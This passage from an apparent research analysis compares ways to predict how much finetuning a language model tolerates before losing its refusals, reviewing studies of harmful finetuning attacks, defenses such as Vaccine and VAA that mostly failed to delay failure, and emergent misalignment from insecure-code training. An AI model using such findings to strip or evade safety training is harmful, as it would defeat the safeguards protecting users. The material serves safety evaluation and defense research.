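Extra training on about 10,000 safety examples lowered this eigenvalue roughly a hundredfold in most layers. Finetuning on 100 Alpaca examples then made the middle layers even less sensitive, but it raised the eigenvalue by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer's output projection, the matrix that returns the layer's result to the main stream of the network. For a science quiz, the corresponding increase was only a factor of 1.2.

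In the quadratic approximation, the margin, meaning the distance to a fixed drop in log-probability, is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue. A hundredfold decrease in λ should therefore make the margin ten times as long, and an 11.2-fold increase should shorten it by a factor of 3.3. Finetuning on 100 Alpaca examples still broke the model with extra safety training, and its ASR ended only about 16 points below the original's, although its starting sensitivity suggested it would be much more robust.

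Part of the change in λ may reflect the model's confidence. A model that assigns a refusal 0.99 probability has little room to raise it, so the gradient is small. In a simple choice between two responses, raising the probability of refusal from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the squared gradient 100 times smaller. Finetuning that makes the model less sure of its refusals should make the gradient larger, and the higher sensitivity would then be a symptom of the damage. But lost confidence alone doesn't explain why the middle layers became flatter.

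Guo and colleagues argue that the last layer causes the failure. They replaced the finetuned model's last-layer output at the first position of the response with the safe model's, which recovered 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. But very little computation follows the last layer, so this swap would restore most of the preference wherever the damage had occurred. The signals in the earlier layers are more informative. In the finetuned model, the refusal signal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and reached a higher level.

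A more direct test is to suppress the sensitivity and check whether the models still refuse harmful requests. Guo and colleagues finetuned the models with ASAM, an optimizer that favors flat regions of the loss. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ASR after 100 Alpaca examples was 32.7% with ASAM, compared with 63.6% for ordinary finetuning. After 5,000 examples, ASAM no longer helped, with an ASR of 60.3% compared with 57.9% for ordinary finetuning.

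The damage was easy to reverse. Training on ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0% after finetuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after finetuning on 5,000. So the failed models were probably still close to the safe set, at least along the path that safety training takes.

### When does the path first cross the boundary?

Structural engineers have methods for systems whose condition changes over time. In the example in UQ[py]Lab's *Reliability*, a part with resistance R weakens at a constant rate b while the load S(t) varies, so the limit state function is

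g(t) = R − bt − S(t).

The earlier part has a mean resistance of 10, a mean load of 4 and a combined standard deviation of 2.5. If it loses 0.1 of resistance per year, its reliability index falls from 2.4 to 1.6 in 20 years. The index of 1.6 describes only year 20, and the part may have broken under an extreme load before then, for example in year 12.

*Time-variant reliability using time-dependent surrogate models* (2026) therefore distinguishes the instantaneous failure probability, P(g(t) ≤ 0) at one time t, from the cumulative one,

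P(g(t) ≤ 0 for some t between 0 and T).

Problems of the second kind are called first-passage problems, because the system fails when it first crosses the boundary. Engineers need both probabilities. In *A control variate method for threshold crossing probabilities of plastic deformation* (2025), a structure fails in one way if its total deformation ever exceeds a limit, and in another if its permanent deformation is too large at the end.

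The same choice arises in finetuning. A company that releases only the final model needs to know whether that model is safe, while one that keeps training a model as customers use it needs every version to be safe. Finetuning tolerance measured in steps is a first-passage time, meaning the number of steps until the model first becomes unsafe.

The two questions can have different answers if safety recovers during finetuning. When Guo and colleagues finetuned the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples, its ASR was about 11 points lower after 5,000 Alpaca examples than after 100. These were separate runs, and both models would fail any reasonable threshold, but the results show that more finetuning doesn't always mean a higher ASR.

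If weights moved like a continuous random walk with no drift, and the boundary were flat, the probability of crossing the boundary at some point would be exactly twice the probability of being past it at the end. With a β of 3 at the end, the failure probability would rise modestly, from 0.00135 to 0.0027. Finetuning has drift and its path can curve, so no such simple rule connects the two probabilities.

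A common way to calculate first passage is to estimate the outcrossing rate, which is how often the system moves from safe to failed per unit of time. In *The PHI2 method*, Andrieu-Renaud, Sudret and Lemaire (2004) estimated this rate with ordinary FORM or SORM. Their method finds the reliability index at two nearby times and calculates the probability that the system is safe at the first and failed at the second. For linear structures under Gaussian loads, the failure boundary at each instant is flat, and *Surface decomposition method for sensitivity analysis of first-passage dynamic reliability* (2025) treats first passage as the union of the failures at individual instants.

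A model's refusals depend only on its present weights, not on how it reached them, so with a fixed test the failure boundary stays in place throughout finetuning. This makes language models simpler than structures whose failure depends on the order of past loads, which the usual methods don't handle, according to *A two-level Kriging-based approach with active learning* (2020). The rising sensitivity that Guo and colleagues measured means that the weights have moved to a place where refusal responds differently to small changes, not that the boundary has moved, as it would if a steel part weakened.

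Because the boundary is fixed, no finetuning path can cross it until the weights have moved at least the distance from their starting point to the nearest failure. This assumes that the distance is exact and that the same metric is used throughout. The distance doesn't show how many steps the path will take or whether it will head toward that failure at all. An averaged score doesn't give a minimum distance, because a directed path can reach a failure that random samples miss.

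Following real finetuning paths would answer the first-passage question more directly. One could run 40 finetuning jobs, save ten checkpoints from each, and record the first checkpoint at which the ASR exceeds the threshold. The 400 tests would show what share of jobs is still safe after a given amount of training. The tests could miss a brief failure between checkpoints, and the result would apply only to the kinds of jobs sampled.

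## Which measure better predicts how much finetuning a model tolerates?

Nobody knows yet, because no published study appears to have tested both measures on the same models. Existing evidence covers one kind of measure or the other, and much of it is about general ability rather than refusal.

### VISAGE's own test

Peng and colleagues present VISAGE as a measure of finetuning risk that needs no assumptions about the finetuning data. Their evidence is a comparison of two models. They fully finetuned each model for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, then measured its attack success rate on all 520 AdvBench prompts.

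| | Llama-2-7B-chat | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VISAGE score | 85.32 | 73.26 |
| ASR before finetuning | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| ASR after 10 harmful examples | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| ASR after 50 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| ASR after 100 | 95.4% | 96.7% |

The model with the higher score had the lower ASR each time. But the three finetuning rows all compare the same two models, and a score with no predictive value would have an even chance of ordering them correctly. The gaps are also small, at 21 prompts out of 520 after finetuning on 10 examples and 7 after 100. On the shorter list of 80 prompts, both models reached 100% after 100 examples. Peng and colleagues report one figure per setting, so it is unclear whether another random seed would reverse the order.

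A bigger problem is that both models had failed almost completely by the first measurement. For any failure threshold between 2.5% and 85%, both models tolerate fewer than 10 examples, so the table can't show which crossed the threshold first. It compares how unsafe the models became after they failed, not how much finetuning they tolerated.

If Vicuna's true score is 77.37, as in the paper's other table, the order stays the same but the gap shrinks from 12 points to 8.

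Starting ASR predicts nearly the same order as VISAGE and takes very little work to measure. Across the paper's four main models, the two rankings differ only in the order of the two Llama models, whose starting ASRs differ by a single prompt. A convincing test of which measure predicts better would need models that the two rank very differently.

Peng and colleagues also finetuned both models on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones. They report a resulting ASR of 0.2% for Llama 2 and 1.3% for Vicuna. Adding the safe examples lowered the ASR by about 95 points, while the two models never differed by more than 4 points on the same data. A score that doesn't account for the finetuning data can at best predict how models compare when they are finetuned on the same data.

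That would still be useful if models kept roughly the same order from one dataset to the next. Guo and colleagues' results on Alpaca and Dolly show that two models can swap places. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) make a broader comparison for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. They finetuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and ranked the models by how much their behavior worsened. The Spearman correlation between the rankings from two datasets is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. It averaged 0.80 over pairs of datasets, and the lowest value was 0.33. Each combination of model and dataset had only one seed, but the result suggests that models differ in a fairly stable way that a single score could predict,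 at least for this kind of failure.

### Training a model to resist noise

The best evidence for averaging comes from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues changed a model's resistance to noise and then finetuned it. They pretrained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights. At each step they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights, computed the gradient at the noisy weights, and used it to update the original weights.

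For comparison, they trained the same model with AdamW, an ordinary optimizer; with continuous dropout, which adds noise to a network's internal signals; and with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains against an approximate worst-case weight change. They then finetuned each model on several datasets and measured its loss on the original pretraining text, where a higher loss means the model has forgotten more.

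The table gives the losses at the longest distances they tested. The distances in units follow from the number of weights.

| Pretraining method | Random noise, 394 units | Web text, 3.9 units | Math, 3.9 units | Code, 3.9 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 3.52 | 6.69 | 4.57 | 5.18 |
| Dropout, strong | 3.72 | 7.60 | 7.47 | 7.87 |
| Dropout, weak | 4.97 | 10.42 | 11.79 | 11.72 |
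| SAM, strong | 5.01 | 8.26 | 5.88 | 5.55 |
| SAM, weak | 6.62 | 8.64 | 8.10 | 8.21 |
| AdamW | 7.41 | 8.53 | 7.64 | 8.07 |

The model trained on Gaussian noise forgot the least in every column and also did best on a fourth dataset, Alpaca. Chen and colleagues conclude that lower degradation under noise translates strictly into less forgetting under finetuning.

The other five models don't fit that conclusion well. Weak dropout gave the third-best resistance to noise but the worst forgetting on all three datasets in the table. The Spearman correlation between the noise column and the finetuning columns is 0.60 for web text and 0.49 for math and code. With only six models, correlations of that size could easily arise by chance.

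Noise training's advantage over worst-case training also depends on distance. After 1.7 units of finetuning, the model with strong SAM had a lower loss than the noise-trained model on all three datasets, and at 2.3 units its loss was still slightly lower on web text and code. SAM also estimates the worst direction from a single gradient step, so it only roughly approximates training against the true worst case. However, SAM used twice as much compute for the same number of steps.

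These results are also evidence against Chen and colleagues' claim that benign finetuning does no more damage than random noise. Noise of 394 units raised the noise-trained model's loss from 3.11 to 3.52, while 3.9 units of finetuning on web text raised it to 6.69. Resistance to noise might help rank models, but it does not measure how far finetuning can safely move the weights.

In a longer run of 300,000 steps, finetuning on Alpaca raised the loss on the original text by 0.55 for the AdamW model and by 0.40 for the noise-trained one. The noise-trained model learned the new data at nearly the same rate, so learning less doesn't alone explain why it forgot less.

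All of this concerns general ability. The 127-million-weight GPT-2 model doesn't refuse requests, and it probably has no basin either, since Chen and colleagues found a smooth landscape in a Qwen model four times its size. It is not yet known whether the same training would protect a large model's refusals.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that training against worst-case changes also reduces forgetting. It compares how much of the original ability each model keeps at a finetuning loss that every model can reach. This is fairer than comparing models that have moved the same distance, because a model could then look robust by having learned less. The paper also adds random noise to the pretrained weights, at 0.9% to 2.5% of each layer's norm. VISAGE's sampled copies are about 5% apart, so that whole range fits between two neighboring copies.

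### What curvature can and can't predict

For small changes, the difference between the two kinds of measure comes down to which curvature they use. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) proves that if the loss is quadratic, Gaussian noise of standard deviation λ raises it on average by

½λ² Tr(H),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives and Tr(H), its trace, is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. A worst-case distance depends on the largest curvature instead. Suppose that one model has 1,000 directions with a curvature of 1 and another has a single direction with a curvature of 1,000. Both respond identically to noise on average, but the second model's worst-case margin is 32 times shorter.

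Even full knowledge of the curvature may not be enough to predict how much finetuning a model tolerates. The same paper takes three OLMo models pretrained on 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens, finetunes them on news classification, and measures the loss along the line from the pretrained weights to the finetuned ones. It concludes that curvature at the starting point does not sufficiently explain how sensitive the models are to finetuning. The √(2c/λ) shortcut for the reliability index could easily have the same problem.

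Chen and colleagues also disagree with this 2025 paper about the effect of more pretraining. They saw basins widen as pretraining went on and suggest that extra pretraining could make a model more robust, while the 2025 paper finds that models with more pretraining are harder to finetune. If both observations are right, a wider basin doesn't always mean a higher finetuning tolerance.

### A margin divided by its spread

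*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of a measure resembling a reliability index, but the measure uses a model's outputs instead of its weights. It is a margin-to-spread ratio calculated from logits, the scores a language model gives every possible next token. The ratio is the correct token's logit minus the average logit of the wrong tokens, divided by the standard deviation of the wrong tokens' logits. If the correct token scores 12 and the wrong ones average 2 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 5.

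Like Cornell's index, this is a mean margin divided by a standard deviation. But the standard deviation here represents the spread between competing tokens, while in a reliability index it would represent uncertainty about the next finetuning job.

The ratio comes with a guarantee for noisy logits. If the noise on each logit has standard deviation σ and the wrong logits have standard deviation κ, the expected share of wrong tokens that stay below the correct one is at least

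ρ² / (ρ² + 1 + 2σ²/κ²),

where ρ is the ratio. With a ratio of 5 and noise as large as the spread, the share is at least 89%. This is a weak guarantee for a language model, because a single wrong token above the correct one is enough to change the output.

Li and colleagues compared two optimizers, Muon and AdamW, in nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 finetuning runs on models with 30 to 600 million weights. Muon always gave the lower pretraining loss, but once there was enough pretraining data, the AdamW models learned new tasks with less forgetting. The margin-to-spread ratio was likewise higher for Muon when data was scarce and higher for AdamW when it was plentiful. Across 72 checkpoints, the ratio had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the size of the weight perturbation a checkpoint tolerated.

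So a margin measured before finetuning can provide information that ordinary performance does not. However, the correlation of 0.83 is for perturbed weights, and the evidence on finetuning itself is the matching reversal between two optimizers. Like Chen and colleagues' experiment, the study measured ability, not safety. A safety version might compare the logits of tokens that begin a refusal with those of tokens that begin a harmful answer.

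### Scores that take direction into account

The closest existing relative of a reliability index for refusal is the Overlap Score of Springer and colleagues. To compute it, one takes the change that finetuning made to a weight matrix, compresses it to 4,096 numbers with a random projection P, and evaluates

(P ΔW)ᵀ F (P ΔW),

where ΔW is the change written out as one long list and F is the Fisher matrix for safe responses, compressed in the same way. Apart from the compression and a factor of ½, this is the drop in the log-probability of safe responses that the quadratic approximation predicts.

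In principle, the score converts into a margin because the drop grows with the square of the update's length. If an update has a predicted drop of 0.5 and the model fails at a drop of 2, an update in the same direction could be twice as long before the model failed.

Springer and colleagues finetuned two models on seven datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the harmfulness of the models' responses to 520 AdvBench prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. Before finetuning, the average rating was 1.24 for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.11 for Llama-3.2-3B.

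| Finetuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Grade-school math | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples most like harmful data | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
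| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full finetuning, the Overlap Score was high for the harmful examples and the two bad-advice datasets, and much lower for the three benign datasets at the top of the table. The selected Alpaca examples did nearly as much damage as the bad advice, but their score was not clearly different from the benign datasets' scores.

A measure that separates benign datasets from harmful ones doesn't necessarily predict how much damage each will do. Math training is in the benign group, yet it raised Qwen's harmfulness rating to 3.42, close to the 3.68 from the selected Alpaca examples. A low Overlap Score for math on that model would have failed to predict most of the damage.

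With LoRA finetuning, the score had no clear relation to harm. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weight matrices, which would make a Fisher matrix from the original model less relevant. This is a serious limitation because LoRA is a common way to adapt open models.

The compression may also distort the score. A random projection to 4,096 numbers estimates the overlap between two vectors with a typical error of 1/64 of the product of their lengths. If the true overlap is smaller than that, the score mostly reflects the update's length. Ranking the seven datasets by update length alone would show how much the Fisher matrix adds.

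The Overlap Score can't yet rank models, because it compares finetuning jobs for a single model. Springer and colleagues describe it as a way to assess risk before deployment using only the dataset and a Fisher matrix, but their formula includes the weight change, so someone has to run the finetuning first. By then it is simpler to test the finetuned model's refusals. A forecast would have to use something available earlier, such as the update after the first few steps.

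In *LoX* (2025), researchers gave Llama-2-7B different amounts of safety training and then finetuned it on grade-school math. The ASR afterwards was 33% for the model with 22,500 safety examples and 15% for the one with 65,600. They also measured how prominent safety information was in the leading directions of the weights, and found that models that kept more of this prominence through finetuning lost less safety. But how much a model keeps, too, can be measured only after finetuning. The number of safety examples is known beforehand, at least to the developer, and would make a sensible baseline.

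The directional tolerances in *AsFT* rank models differently depending on the direction. Llama-2 tolerated a longer move than Gemma-2 toward a harmful model, but a shorter one along the alignment direction. Finetuning all three models on the same data would show which ranking, if either, matches how much finetuning they tolerate.

### Defenses that try to enlarge the margin

Some defenses against harmful finetuning work by widening the safe region around the released weights. If a wider region means a higher tolerance, models with these defenses should stay safe through more finetuning. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defenses on four open models with seven to eight billion weights. They trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples with LoRA for three epochs, or 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. This gave 72 runs, each with 21 checkpoints.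 A grader scored the harmfulness of responses from 0 to 1.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

Three of the six defenses train the model to stay safe under bounded perturbations:

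max L(θ + δ) over all δ in Δ,

where L is the loss for safe and useful behavior and Δ is the set of allowed perturbations. The training lowers this maximum. Two of these defenses, VAA and an unlearning method based on SAM, perturb the weights, and the third, Vaccine, perturbs the model's internal signals. In effect, they try to push out the nearest failure. On Llama-2-7B-chat at the highest learning rate, Vaccine's harmfulness score still rose from 0.013 to 0.393, and the model's general ability improved along the way.

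Distance to failure could still be a good predictor despite this result. A margin only guarantees that a model stays safe until its weights have moved that far, and an attacker with enough finetuning steps will move them that far. The timing of the failures is more informative than the end point. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over the same range of training as in the undefended model. So the defenses barely delayed failure, either because they barely enlarged the margin or because a larger margin didn't slow the attack. Nobody measured the margins of these models, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

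VAA on Zephyr-7B-β was the one combination whose harmfulness stayed low, never exceeding 0.069 at any learning rate. But it started with a general ability score of 0.425, versus 0.664 for the undefended model, so some of its apparent safety may come from being less capable. Such a model would score highly on any margin that ignores ability.

The experiment used one seed per run and one harmful dataset, so it provides no evidence about ordinary finetuning. Its checkpoint schedule is still a good template for measuring how many finetuning steps a model tolerates. The 21 checkpoints are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from step 1 to step 3,375. Each is about 1.5 times as late as the one before, which locates the first failure to within a factor of about 1.5.

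### Watching the checkpoints instead

Someone who controls the finetuning may not need to predict how much of it a model tolerates. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) finetuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps and tested the checkpoints for emergent misalignment. Two of the 12 became misaligned with both random seeds, and three more did with one seed.

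In the seven runs with misalignment, the last safe checkpoint had on average 93% of the skill the model was learning, and in five of them it had at least 90%. A checkpoint counts as safe here if it was not significantly worse than a copy of the model trained on secure code, which is a looser standard than a fixed failure threshold.

In the same runs, finetuning tolerance varied with the random seed. The last safe step for Qwen3-235B was 24 with one seed and 12 with the other, and Llama-3.1-70B became misaligned with only one of its two seeds. A margin computed from the released weights gives the same forecast for both seeds, so it can't explain these differences.

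Schreiber and Goldstein also found that model size and initial alignment were simple predictors. Larger models were more prone to emergent misalignment, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models including GPT-4o. Models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment, with a correlation of −0.60. This second result is less certain than its p-value of 0.002 suggests. A correlation of that size would need about 24 data points to give that p-value, so the calculation probably counts each model's two seeds as independent. A model with a higher initial alignment score can also drop further.

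Chen and colleagues, who average safety scores, reason that larger models should withstand finetuning better because their basins are wider. Schreiber and Goldstein's result conflicts with this prediction, since they found consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion weights. Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relation with size among their eight models. Emergent misalignment is not the same as losing refusals, and a large model may learn more from the insecure code. Still, it would be premature to assume that a wide basin protects a large model before anyone has tested it.

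### A test that would decide the question

A decisive study would compute both measures on a set of released models, finetune all of them on the same jobs, and check which measure better predicts the order in which the models fail. The number of models matters most, and the table shows approximately how many are needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level. The last two rows assume a correlation of 0.5 between the two measures.

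| True Spearman correlation with tolerance | Models needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0.8, compared with zero | 10 |
| 0.5, compared with zero | 31 |
| 0.3, compared with zero | 90 |
| 0.8 for one measure and 0.3 for the other | 21 |
| 0.7 for one measure and 0.5 for the other | 115 |

About 20 models would be enough to show which measure is the better predictor if the gap between them is large. That is realistic, since Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models, including some with added defenses, against nine kinds of tampering. Detecting a small gap would take more than 100 models, and that many with separate pretraining runs would be hard to find. Variants of one base model are easier to make but tend to behave alike. A study could include them if it compared them with one another and didn't count each as an independent model.

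Thirty models would be a reasonable start. All should begin with an ASR well below the failure threshold, say under 5% for a threshold of 20%, and they should include pairs with similar starting ASRs but very different VISAGE scores.

Each model would go through the same eight finetuning jobs. Six could be ordinary, such as general instructions, math, code, medicine, law and summarization, and two malicious. The analysis should keep the two groups separate, because a measure could predict tolerance of one group but not the other. It should also report full finetuning and LoRA separately, given the findings on the Overlap Score.

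The study would measure a model's tolerance as the first of 21 logarithmically spaced checkpoints at which its attack success rate (ASR), measured on at least 520 prompts, exceeds 20%. Models that never cross that threshold would share the top rank. The study should also record how much of the task each model had learned when it crossed the threshold, because otherwise a model that learns slowly would look tolerant.

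Running each job with three seeds would reduce the noise. If results from two seeds correlate at only 0.5, even a perfect predictor of a model's typical tolerance would correlate at 0.71 with results from a single seed. Averaging three seeds raises that maximum to 0.87. In total, the study would need 720 finetuning runs and about 7.9 million graded responses.

The researchers would have to settle the details of both measures before the first run. For VISAGE, they would choose the system prompt, the range of perturbations, and whether to count copies that fail completely. For the reliability index, they would choose the limit state function, the directions to search, and the jobs used to estimate the covariance. Those jobs must differ from the ones in the test, or the index would have an unfair advantage.

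Several cheap baselines belong in the comparison:

- starting ASR;
- model size;
- the number of safety examples, where developers publish it;
- the ASR after a short pilot run of perhaps ten steps.

Estimating the reliability index's covariance takes about 40 finetuning jobs per model, or 1,200 for 30 models, which is more than the test itself requires. Counting the failures among those jobs is another way to forecast how much finetuning a model tolerates, and it takes little extra work. The index would therefore be worth computing mainly if it could distinguish between models that survived all 40 jobs.
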